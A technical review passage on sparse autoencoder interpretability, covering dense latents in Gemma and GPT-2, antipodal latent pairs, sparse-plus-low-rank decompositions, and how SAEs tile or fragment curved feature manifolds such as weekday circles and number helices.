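In research notes from Google DeepMind in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the usual sparsity rules do nothing to prevent dense latents. If latent $i$ is active on a share $p_i$ of tokens, L0 is the sum of the $p_i$. One latent active on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, and so do 50 latents active on 1% each. A penalty on L0 is therefore the same in both cases, and a TopK rule, which fixes L0 in advance, does not distinguish between them either.

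Their remedy adds a term that grows with the square of the frequency, so the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i p_i\Big(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\Big).$$

With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty is 3 for the dense latent and 0.55 in total for the 50 sparse ones. This penalty removed nearly all the dense latents in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the standard JumpReLU penalty, but still compared well with TopK.

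To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent and then predict how strongly the latent would activate on new text. An unweighted average over latents showed no clear pattern. This can mislead, since an SAE could have thousands of latents for particular word pairs, which score well, and a handful of uninterpretable latents that account for most of the reconstruction. When they weighted each latent by its frequency, the new penalty usually did better than the standard one. In every SAE they looked at, more frequent latents tended to be harder to interpret, although some were both frequent and interpretable.

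We would also expect these results if the penalty cut real dense signals into pieces. If twenty latents each cover a twentieth of a continuous variable's range, each is active on about 5% of tokens and escapes most of the penalty. Each might get a reasonable label, but a reader would see twenty narrow features where the model has one variable. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the note that introduced the penalty, similarly objected that dense latents might be axes of a dense subspace, and that splitting them could take the SAE further from the model's features while its scores went up. The researchers replied that this was plausible and that they had released the method as an idea to build on. In the note's conclusions, they had already raised the possibility that some dense latents are legitimate and others pathological.

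According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every SAE in that collection was later trained with a frequency penalty, which prevented high-frequency latents from forming. The absence of these latents is therefore no evidence that the underlying models lack dense signals.

### Do dense latents come from the model?

The most direct test is to remove the suspected dense signal and retrain the SAE. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK SAE on activations from layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They then zeroed the part of every activation that lay in the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned virtually no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as usual. The results were the same for SAEs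 with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

If the training procedure created dense latents regardless of the data, the second SAE should have made new ones out of the remaining directions. It didn't, which is good evidence that dense latents depend on a particular part of the residual stream. The result is weaker evidence about what that part contains, because many weak sparse features that share a subspace could also produce a dense latent, and removing the subspace would remove those features too. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, but they cannot yet distinguish them from truly dense features.

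An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learned a stable subspace of dense latents, but the individual latents varied. This is a milder form of the rotation problem. Dense latents are active together so often that a sparsity rule does little to determine which axes the SAE learns within the subspace.

Brian Chen and Josh Batson found dense features in a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the output of the MLP layers instead of reconstructing an activation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), they examined the ten densest of its 30 million features and offered plausible interpretations for six. Most of these had to do with tokenisation and grammar, such as content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end. Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have some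 interpretable role, because training had not split them into narrower features even in so large a dictionary.

### Why they come in opposite pairs

Dense SAE latents usually have a partner that points the other way. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score. For latents $i$ and $j$, they multiply the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, and the score of latent $i$ is the largest product over all $j$:

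$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\; \cos\big(w^{\mathrm{enc}}_i, w^{\mathrm{enc}}_j\big)\,\cos\big(w^{\mathrm{dec}}_i, w^{\mathrm{dec}}_j\big).$$

Two exactly opposite latents score $(-1)\times(-1) = 1$. Two identical latents would also score 1, but the researchers found none. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The trend held in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

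The pairs arise because latent strengths can't be negative. Suppose an activation contains a variable $y$ that is spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the SAE's constant term is −1, a single latent can represent $y$ with strength $y + 1$, which averages 1. Two opposite latents, one for positive values and one for negative, have an average total strength of 0.5, so an $\ell_1$ penalty favors the pair. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* solves the one-dimensional case exactly, showing that the optimal SAE uses one latent if the variable is sparse and two opposite ones if it is dense. Pairing also fits the observation that dense latents are never active on more than half of tokens, since each latent's partner is active on the other half.

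When Sun and colleagues used an activation function that allows negative strengths, the pairs disappeared, so the pairing is an artefact of the SAE, even if the line that each pair covers is real. A count of dense latents therefore overstates the number of dense variables by up to a factor of two.

Chen and Batson found no opposite pairs of features in their transcoder. The two most complementary features, one for places where a sentence is unlikely to end and one for places where it might, had a cosine similarity of −0.14. They don't regard this as a contradiction, because a transcoder's features describe transformations, and two opposite values of one variable don't have to come from opposite transformations.

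*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether the two ends of a line have opposite meanings, such as past and future, using SAEs whose latents can take either sign. Pushing a latent up or down had opposite effects on the model, but judges who did not know which SAE they were looking at could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides. Two-sided latents were also uncommon. In the middle of Pythia-1B's residual stream, five of the 64 strongest latents counted as two-sided, and in SmolLM3-3B at most one did.

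### What do dense latents track?

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of public Gemma 2 2B SAEs into six classes, using an automated test for each.

| Class | What it tracks | Test | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 | Sentence and paragraph before layer 10, whole text throughout |
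| Context-binding | Which of two ideas in the current text is active | Over 75% of steering flips in the right direction | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | For some latents, how uncertain the next-token prediction is | Over 20% of the encoder's length in the ten directions that affect output least | Last layers |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 most promoted or suppressed tokens share an initial | Final layer |
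| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | AUC above 0.75 | Mainly early layers |
| PC1 | First principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 | One pair in most layers |

(AUC is the chance that a test ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

A model would plausibly need several of these variables on every token. For instance, how far a sentence has run affects how likely the next token is to be a full stop. Inserting extra line breaks for formatting didn't reset the paragraph latents, so they seem to follow real paragraphs rather than newline characters.

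The cutoffs are loose, though. A rank correlation of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks. A latent with 20% of its length in a subspace has only 4% of its squared length there, although that is about ten times what a random direction would have. A latent that passes one of these tests is related to the variable but not necessarily explained by it. Even with these cutoffs, Sun and colleagues have explained fewer than half of the dense latents.

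The PC1 class is smaller than earlier work suggested. Stolfo, Wu and Sachan (2025) reported in *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* that dense latents line up with the directions of highest variance. In the later, fuller study, one pair covered most of PC1, but the other dense latents had little of their length even in the top five components, so dense latents are not the same as top principal components.

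The nullspace latents include the best-supported mechanism in the list. Before producing its output, Gemma rescales the final activation to a standard size and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every possible next token a score. Some directions barely affect these scores directly but still count toward the activation's size. Suppose the part that affects the scores has length 1, and the model adds a component of length $\sqrt{3}$ in one of the other directions. The total length goes from 1 to 2, so the rescaling halves every score. A token that led another by 4 now leads by 2, and its odds over the other token fall from about 55:1 to about 7:1. The added component therefore lowers the model's confidence without changing which token is most likely.

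At layer 25, Sun and colleagues found a pair of dense latents whose combined value correlates strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of its uncertainty. Removing the signal along the pair's direction made predictions more certain, as the mechanism implies. Most of this effect vanished when they held the rescaling factor fixed. About 40% of the dense latents at this layer are nullspace latents. Removing some nullspace latents outside this pair barely changed entropy, so their function is still unknown.

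### Steering the context-binding latents

Context-binding latents are unusual because they seem to have no fixed meaning. They stay active over long stretches of text, and which latent in a pair is active often changes with the topic. In one text, a pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference.

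To test whether Gemma uses these directions, Sun and colleagues gave it passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent in a pair had been active. Gemma continued each passage twice, first normally and then after they removed the activation's component along the line between the two latents and added a push toward one of them at twice its earlier strength. Another language model judged whether each continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear. The score is the share of changed verdicts that moved in the direction of the push.

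If steering had no systematic effect, about half of the changes should be in the right direction. Several pairs in the middle layers exceeded 75%, and the best reached 81.5%. The analysis included only pairs with at least 40 changes, and with 40 changes, 75% is about three standard errors above 50%. That is convincing for a pair chosen in advance, but somewhat less convincing for the best of many pairs.

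The judge called 2–5% of the cases unclear when shown phrases from the same text, but 53–80% when shown phrases that activated the same latents in other texts. So the push has a specific effect, but one that can be described only in terms of the current passage. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a direction works like a register, holding a pointer to whatever idea is active, though they can't rule out that it represents a general property too abstract for anyone to have named.

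### The sparse-plus-low-rank model

Suppose that dense latents do reflect a small dense subspace. The natural model of an activation is then

$$x = Lz + Ds + \varepsilon .$$

$L$ has $r$ columns, with $r$ much smaller than the dimension of $x$, and all $r$ entries of $z$ may be non-zero on every token. $D$ is a large dictionary, and $s$ has only a few non-zero entries. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what neither part describes. An ordinary SAE has to represent $Lz$ with columns of $D$. If it uses a pair of opposite latents for each dense dimension, 24 dense dimensions would take up about 24 of its active latents on every token, and the total number active is often below 100.

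The model's ancestor is robust principal component analysis, which statisticians developed for data with a few gross errors. Candès, Li and colleagues (2009), in *Robust Principal Component Analysis?*, start with a matrix $M$ that is the sum of a low-rank matrix and a sparse one. They recover both by solving

$$\min_{A,\,B}\; \|A\|_* + \lambda \|B\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad A + B = M .$$

Here $\|A\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $A$, a proxy for its rank, and $\|B\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $B$, a proxy for how many are non-zero. Under suitable conditions, the solution is exactly the original pair, however large the sparse errors are.

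Those conditions exclude cases where a matrix is both low-rank and sparse. A matrix with a single non-zero entry has rank 1, for example, so it could belong to either part. The theorem therefore requires the low-rank part to be spread over many rows and columns (a property called incoherence). As *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (2010) explains, it also assumes that the non-zero entries of the sparse part lie at random positions, since otherwise that part could itself be low-rank. For an $n \times n$ matrix, $\lambda = 1/\sqrt{n}$ then recovers both parts with a probability that rapidly approaches 1 as $n$ grows. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (2012) notes that recovery is possible even when the rank is almost proportional to the size of the matrix and the number of non-zero entries in the sparse part is proportional to the total number of entries. It also mentions extensions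 that allow small dense noise, which would correspond to $\varepsilon$.

Massive activations are close to the excluded case. If each column of $M$ is one token's activation, the massive activations form a block that fills only a few coordinates on 1–3% of tokens. The block lies nearly along one direction, so its rank is about 1. It could reasonably be called either low-rank or sparse, so it is best to remove it before looking for a dense component.

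The robust PCA theorem doesn't apply directly to language models, because it assumes that the sparse part is sparse in the original coordinates. An SAE's sparse part is sparse only in a dictionary that has to be learned at the same time. Also, if a feature's direction lies inside the span of $L$, its contribution can move from $Ds$ to $Lz$ without changing $x$, which makes $s$ sparser. A feature active on 15% of tokens is an obvious candidate for this move, whether or not it belongs with the others in the dense subspace.

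The second difficulty is that even a perfect split identifies only the subspace of the low-rank component. The rotation argument applies within that subspace, so we can't treat the columns of $L$ as features without further assumptions that select them.

### A side channel with 24 dimensions

Deng, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, implemented this model by training SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in parallel with a rank-24 linear bottleneck. The bottleneck compresses each activation to 24 numbers and expands them again, with no sparsity constraint, and the SAE reconstructs the rest. The researchers tried two SAE designs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size).

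The number of dense latents fell by up to 84%. The remaining latents also became more useful at the same sparsity. Small sets of them predicted labels such as topic more accurately, and deleting the latents for one concept affected that concept more selectively. Deng and colleagues call the absorbed part a "computational scaffold", and they report three kinds of ablation to show that the model depends on it:

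| What they removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| The scaffold | Next-token loss rises 7.5-fold |
| The top 24 principal components | Next-token loss rises 2.8-fold |
| The 787 sparse latents most aligned with the scaffold | Next-token loss rises 2.9-fold |
| The scaffold | Topic classification on MMLU, a set of exam questions, falls from 98.7% to chance |
| 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topics | Topic classification hardly changes |

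The fall in dense latents is the firmest of these results. It shows that most dense latents at this layer describe signals that fit in about 24 dimensions, roughly 1% of the residual stream. This agrees with the retraining experiment. Sun and colleagues deleted the subspace, while Deng and colleagues let a separate component represent it, and in both cases the SAE mostly stopped producing dense latents.

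It is weaker evidence that the absorbed content is unsuited to sparse coding. A linear channel with no sparsity penalty learns whatever reduces squared error most, which is why a linear autoencoder trained alone finds the top principal components. The scaffold consists of top components and outlier coordinates, as it would for almost any activations with a steep spectrum. If L0 counts only the sparse latents, the new SAE also uses 24 more numbers per token than the ordinary SAE, so a fair comparison would give the ordinary SAE 24 more as well.

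The better probing results don't show that the component is low-rank either. *ReSAE* subtracts the part of an activation that earlier layers predict linearly, using a full matrix with no limit on rank. This also improved probing accuracy with five latents in Pythia-1.4B, from 84.9% to 87.9% at an L0 of 40. Removing a large, predictable part before sparse coding may help for reasons that have little to do with that part's dimension.

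Varying the channel's rank could settle this. If the number of dense latents fell steeply as the rank increased to some $r$ and then levelled off, that would suggest a separate component of rank $r$. A gradual decline would suggest that the channel captures the strongest directions of a spectrum with no natural break.

There is some evidence that a channel outside the sparse code works better than a latent reserved inside it. When Delisle and Tan initialized one latent along PC1 in GPT-2, the median number of latents that tile PC1 dropped from 65 to one, but the error outside PC1 rose from 14.9% to 16.5%. Their bypass, effectively a rank-1 channel outside the sparse code, reduced that error in every affected model.

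### Does damage show that information was stored there?

The 7.5-fold rise in loss is too large to be explained by the scaffold holding a great deal of information. Gemma 2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model with no information about the text could still get a loss of $\ln 256{,}000 \approx 12.5$ by giving every token the same probability. A 7.5-fold rise stays below 12.5 only if the original loss was under 1.66. The larger Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B have losses of about 2.6 on Wikipedia text. If Gemma's was similar, its loss without the scaffold is about 19.5, which means it is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. Missing information would make the predictions less certain, whereas this looks like the later layers are receiving inputs unlike any in training.

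Deng and colleagues describe the 24-dimensional subspaces found by the bottleneck and by PCA as geometrically almost identical, yet removing the bottleneck's subspace does far more damage. They take this to mean that the bottleneck finds something important that PCA misses. But a small mismatch between the subspaces could also do harm by leaving part of a massive activation behind. Suppose a token's activation is 50 times the ordinary length and lies along PC1. Removing the top principal components deletes it completely. If PC1 makes an angle of 8° with the bottleneck's subspace, projecting out that subspace leaves $50 \sin 8° \approx 7$ times the ordinary length, in a direction almost perpendicular to PC1. The next layer then rescales its input, so this leftover affects it at full strength, on exactly the tokens that many attention heads use as a fixed target. This is only a conjecture about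 Gemma, but repeating the comparison without the massive-activation tokens would be an easy way to test it.

Delisle and Tan found that Llama-3.1-8B needs PC1 to be roughly the right size at each token position, so disrupting it damages the model even though PC1 carries almost no information about the text.

The fall in topic classification to chance would be harder to explain away, provided the classifier was retrained after the removal. A classifier fitted to intact activations can fail on altered ones just because its inputs have shifted. But if a classifier retrained on the other 2,280 dimensions still did no better than guessing, that would show that the topic was confined to the scaffold. This would be surprising, since the words in an exam question usually reveal its subject, and information about which words appeared should be present in many directions.

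The sparse ablations have the converse problem. Deleting 2,048 topic latents leaves topic classification intact, which Deng and colleagues read as redundancy in the sparse dictionary. That reading is fair, and the result is evidence against trying to control what a model knows by switching off a list of latents. But it doesn't show where the model stores the topic, because the remaining latents may also carry it.

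A stronger test would swap the component instead of deleting it. Researchers could take the 24 numbers from a question about law and insert them into a question about chemistry. If the model then behaved as if the subject were law, unfamiliar inputs alone couldn't explain the result. The steering experiment on context-binding latents comes closer to this test, because it moved continuations toward a specific idea rather than only degrading them. Current evidence suggests that models carry a small dense component that ordinary SAEs represent awkwardly, and some of it (text position, prediction entropy) has a known use, but it is much less certain how much information about content the component holds.

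### Is a low-rank part easier to interpret once isolated?

Twenty-four numbers per token are easier to work with than 2,304, partly because ICA is much less likely to mistake noise for structure. With a million tokens, ICA on the full residual stream of Gemma 2 2B can find directions with an excess kurtosis of about 5 in pure noise. In 24 dimensions, the corresponding error is a few hundredths at most, so even slightly non-Gaussian variables would stand out. If the dense component consisted of independent variables, at most one of them Gaussian, ICA should be able to recover the right axes.

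It is doubtful that these variables are independent. A newline usually follows a full stop, so distance from the start of the sentence is correlated with distance from the start of the paragraph. Sun and colleagues had trouble separating the latents for the two, and suspect that some are linear combinations of both. There may be no unsupervised way to separate such variables, but a researcher who already has a candidate variable can test how well the whole subspace predicts it, without finding individual axes.

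Interpreting a dense variable also requires different evidence. The standard way to label a sparse latent is to read the texts where it is most active and assume it means nothing elsewhere. A dense variable has a meaningful value on every token, so its top examples show only one end of its range. Sun and colleagues found the position latents by correlating the full projection along a direction with a measured distance, deliberately ignoring the SAE's threshold. This method works when someone has already guessed what the variable represents. For the entropy direction, the guess came from the weights, which show that the direction barely affects the output scores.

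Context-binding directions are harder to interpret because if a direction's meaning is set separately in each text, examples from different texts won't reveal a common one. Isolating the direction helps only a little. To explain it, we would have to identify which earlier components write to it, how they determine what it represents in a given passage, and how later layers recover that meaning.

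## What happens when the structure is curved?

A network can also represent a quantity such as a date or a color as a position along a curve or surface, instead of as a strength along one direction. Researchers call the curve or surface a feature manifold. Several coordinates are non-zero at every position on the manifold, so the feature looks dense even if one or two numbers would specify it.

When the structure is curved, an activation can still be a sparse sum of points from a few manifolds. An ordinary feature is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray.

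### Covering a circle with straight directions

Suppose an SAE has $n$ latents spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with one active at a time. If the nearest latent is at an angle $\varphi$ from a point, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$ and the squared error is $\sin^2\varphi$. The worst points lie halfway between two latents, so

$$\text{worst error} = \sin^2\frac{\pi}{n}.$$

That is 15% of the energy with 8 latents and 1% with 32. Two coordinates, both non-zero almost everywhere, reproduce every point exactly.

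One-latent codes do much worse on surfaces with more dimensions. A worst error of 1% requires every point to lie within about 0.1 radians of a latent. Dividing the area of the surface by the area that one latent covers gives a lower bound on the number of latents:

| Surface | Latents needed, one active at a time | Coordinates for an exact code |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 32 | 2 |
| Ordinary sphere (two-dimensional surface) | at least 400 | 3 |
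| Three-dimensional sphere | at least 4,700 | 4 |
| Six-dimensional sphere | at least 6.4 million | 7 |

Each extra dimension adds one coordinate but multiplies the number of latents needed by more than ten. An SAE with a dictionary of realistic size therefore has to activate several latents at once to represent a higher-dimensional feature.

Even a one-dimensional curve can take up many coordinates if it bends enough. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) recounts Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that three mid-sized language models represent whole numbers on a generalised helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and use it for addition and subtraction. Such a curve needs a sine and a cosine for each period plus a straight axis, so one integer can occupy nine coordinates. An activation that combined 20 such quantities could have 180 non-zero coordinates, which is more than many SAEs allow.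 It would look broadband under a sparse method, even though 20 labels and 20 numbers would describe it.

### How many latents can one manifold absorb?

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask whether common manifolds could use up latents that an SAE would otherwise spend on rarer features. In their model, feature $i$ appears on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and the SAE divides its $N$ latents between features to minimise

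$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i),$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$ when it has $n_i$ latents. They assume that $p_i$ falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and $L_i$ as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features discovered grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because finer tiling of common manifolds keeps paying off. In one simulation with a single manifold and otherwise simple on/off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

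Whether this happens in practice depends on the shape of the manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, where every point has the same length, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when the points also varied in length, adding latents stopped helping after about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. Varying length seems more realistic, because Engels and colleagues found that the first principal component of their day and month features was an intensity direction, which makes each "circle" closer to a cone.

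The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, based on how quickly latent frequencies fall in two Gemma Scope SAEs, but this looks like a mistake. The slopes they measured, −0.57 and −0.74, correspond to $-(1+\alpha)$ in their notation, which would make $\alpha$ negative and the scaling harmless. A second estimate, from language model scaling laws, gives 0.07 to 0.34, which is above the $\beta$ of the hollow spheres. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

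They also looked for tiling directly, since latents that tile a small manifold should have close neighbors. In some SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbor with a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE where they examined these latents, all of them were dead. This is evidence against fine tiling but not coarse tiling, because neighbors among 32 latents evenly spaced on a circle have a similarity of 0.98, while neighbors among 8 have a similarity of 0.71.

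### Are the circles continuous?

Engels and colleagues found their circles by grouping SAE latents with similar directions, reconstructing activations from one group at a time, and testing whether the result was irreducible. Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the ones for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 15th and 28th, though not necessarily in that order. Few other groups were interpretable, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether this is because such features are rare, because they have more than two dimensions, or because the clustering missed them.

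They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 has the circles as well but got only 8 weekday questions right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it. (Small networks trained on modular addition use circles in a way that researchers understand much better.)

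A circle of days could be a continuous variable, with Monday evening between Monday and Tuesday, or seven separate points arranged in a ring. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that it is continuous, since adding "very early" or "very late" moved a day's activation toward that of a neighboring day.

Better controls point the other way. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven average activations in Llama-3.1-8B and tested the arcs between them:

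- **Sensitivity.** When they moved an activation around the curve at layer 2, later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between.
- **Time of day.** Clock times shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size outside the ring's plane changed it by one to two hours.
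- **Uncertainty.** When a prompt was undecided between two days, activations moved inward toward the center, not along the arc.
- **Ordinary text.** Context shifted all seven days together. After subtracting that shift, they found seven clusters, with nothing systematically in between.

An earlier study had reported smooth changes in behavior along the weekday curve, but Gupta and colleagues got a smooth response only when they intervened close to the output. One latent per day may therefore describe weekdays accurately rather than fail to capture the curve. But days are discrete, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test colors or other continuous quantities. The reason some regions are less sensitive than others is also not fully understood.

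### Codes that use magnitude

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a non-curved code that is even harder to describe with directions than a curve is. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a single state vector from token to token, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks used the same direction for a token wherever it appeared and encoded its position by magnitude.

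If the scale halves at each position, the state for the sequence A, B, C is $A + B/2 + C/4$. The network outputs the dominant token, A, receives it back as its next input, and subtracts it, which leaves B dominant. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. Giving each token its own direction in each position would require 270 directions, but an onion representation needs only 30, which is an advantage in a 64-dimensional state.

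To test three possible codes, they trained interventions to change stored tokens and measured how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

| State size | Separate subspace for each position | Separate subspace for each adjacent pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

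The onion intervention also works on large networks, probably because it is flexible enough to imitate their linear code. Its success there therefore isn't evidence that those networks use onion representations.

Onion codes are a problem for any method that ranks structure by energy. If the scale halves at each position and the token directions are perpendicular, the last five of nine tokens hold 0.4% of the energy. An SAE could explain 99.6% of the variance and still lose those five tokens.

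Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion representations in transformers. They argue that language models also have to fit many features into a small space, which could favor such representations. But the onion works because the network reads back each token and then removes it from the representation, which suits reciting a list but few other tasks.

### How sparse autoencoders break up manifolds

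Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a manifold that lies in a $k$-dimensional flat subspace. In capture, a fixed group of about $k$ latents reconstructs every point. In shattering, each latent covers its own small region and few are active at once. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions are active at once, and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

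Their main theorem gives conditions for capture. Suppose that some $k$ latents span the manifold's subspace, that the SAE's reconstruction error is at most $\lambda$, and that no two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity (ignoring sign) above some

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2k-1}.$$

Then an idealised sparse decoder captures the manifold with an error proportional to $\lambda$.

The result follows mostly from the condition on $\mu$. For a circle, $k = 2$ and the similarity must stay below 1/3. A plane has room for only two such directions, so the condition rules out tiling from the start. It also excludes the opposite pairs of latents that SAEs often learn. The theorem therefore shows that a dictionary without redundant directions can capture manifolds, but it doesn't show that training produces one. It also assumes a greedy search in place of the SAE's encoder.

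A second result is that accurate dictionaries that rebuild activations as weighted averages of stored points cannot separate two circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes when each activation is the sum of one point from each circle. Such a dictionary stores points near these sums, so every stored point is about 1 or more away from either circle.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the three regimes on synthetic data containing 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, with four manifolds active at a time. As they allowed more active latents, TopK SAEs went from shattering to capture to dilution. The best number of active latents therefore depends on the manifolds, which nobody knows in advance for a real model.

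They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on concepts such as color, temperature, age and year. The reconstruction of each manifold kept improving as they added latents to it, even when the number of latents was well above the dimension of the manifold's subspace. From this they conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime.

Some of this fragmentation may be reasonable. On the curve for years, most of the SAEs learned some latents for the last digit, which activate every ten years, and others for the decade. About 20 of these latents can identify any year in a century, compared with 100 if each year had its own, and the scheme matches how people write years. This scheme counts as dilution because the latents overlap, but a reader might find it clearer than coordinates on a helix.

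Tiling may also explain part of the disagreement between SAEs. Individual latents matched poorly across SAE designs, but the latents' activity on inputs from a single manifold was strongly aligned. SAEs that tile the same curve differently would produce this pattern.

### Regrouping latents by co-activation

If an SAE has split a manifold, the remaining task is to find the pieces. Similar directions are an unreliable guide, because latents that span a plane may be perpendicular, and so may tiles on distant parts of a curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead use which latents are active together. They set $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ is active and $-1$ if not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. The log-probability of a pattern of active latents is then

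$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ is active. If the model is correct, $J_{ij}$ is zero exactly when latents $i$ and $j$ are independent given all the others, so it excludes associations that arise only through a third latent.

The sign of $J_{ij}$ indicates how the SAE has represented the manifold. Two latents that jointly span a plane are active together and have a positive coupling. Latents for Monday and Tuesday are almost never active together, so their coupling is negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. A strong coupling of either sign is therefore a reason to group two latents, so the method looks for communities in the absolute values of $J$. It then uses PCA to check whether each group's activity is low-dimensional.

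Without using labels, this procedure recovered manifolds for temperature, color and political bias from one Llama SAE. It also found a previously undescribed manifold for the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text.

The comparison with other measures is less conclusive. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents from each of three known manifolds and checked which measure separated the groups. Ising couplings and a simpler conditional co-activation rate did best, while cosine similarity failed. But they tested only nine latents, and cosine similarity was enough for Engels and colleagues to find days, months and years. Latents can also depend directly on each other without sharing a manifold. For example, latents for French text and for Python code exclude each other because people rarely write the two together. Bhalla and colleagues themselves call regrouping a workaround,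 not a solution.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom had earlier grouped latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. One Gemma cluster activates on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. A hub latent is always active, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". Phrases such as "many of" and "almost all of" activate both the "some of" and "all of" latents, with relative strengths that depend on the amount. Each latent has a sensible label, but only the ratio of their activations gives the position between "some" and "all". A cluster in GPT-2 tracks how far a character is from the start of the last part of a web address.

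These clusters became smaller and rarer in wider SAEs, which Clarke and colleagues interpret as a sign that latents become more independent. The same would also happen if wider SAEs split manifolds into smaller tiles. Tiles that are never active together have a Jaccard similarity of zero, so this method can't group them, but an Ising model can. Repeating the width comparison with Ising couplings would help distinguish the two explanations.

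A more direct solution is to build the groups into the SAE. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers for image models, which apply the sparsity rule to whole groups of latents. The strengths within an active group can vary freely, so one group could represent a whole color circle. In theory, this should reduce tiling (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, 2026). But *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) found that some learned groups still respond to unrelated parts of images.

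### How much apparent density does curvature explain?

Describing representations as curved manifolds gives a short description only if each manifold has few dimensions and few manifolds are active at once. It doesn't shorten the description of a round Gaussian cloud, which isn't concentrated near any lower-dimensional surface.

The manifolds found so far probably account for little of the energy that SAEs miss. Dates, colors and temperatures appear on a small share of tokens, so their curves can't explain reconstruction errors on text that mentions none of them. A quantity that matters on nearly every token would be a better candidate. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* describes one such quantity, the number of characters in a line, which Claude 3.5 Haiku represents on a curved manifold and uses to estimate the distance to the line's end. Tiling could also produce part of the nonlinear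 error, because the active latent switches as the value moves along a curve. But nobody seems to have measured how much of a typical activation's energy lies on known manifolds.

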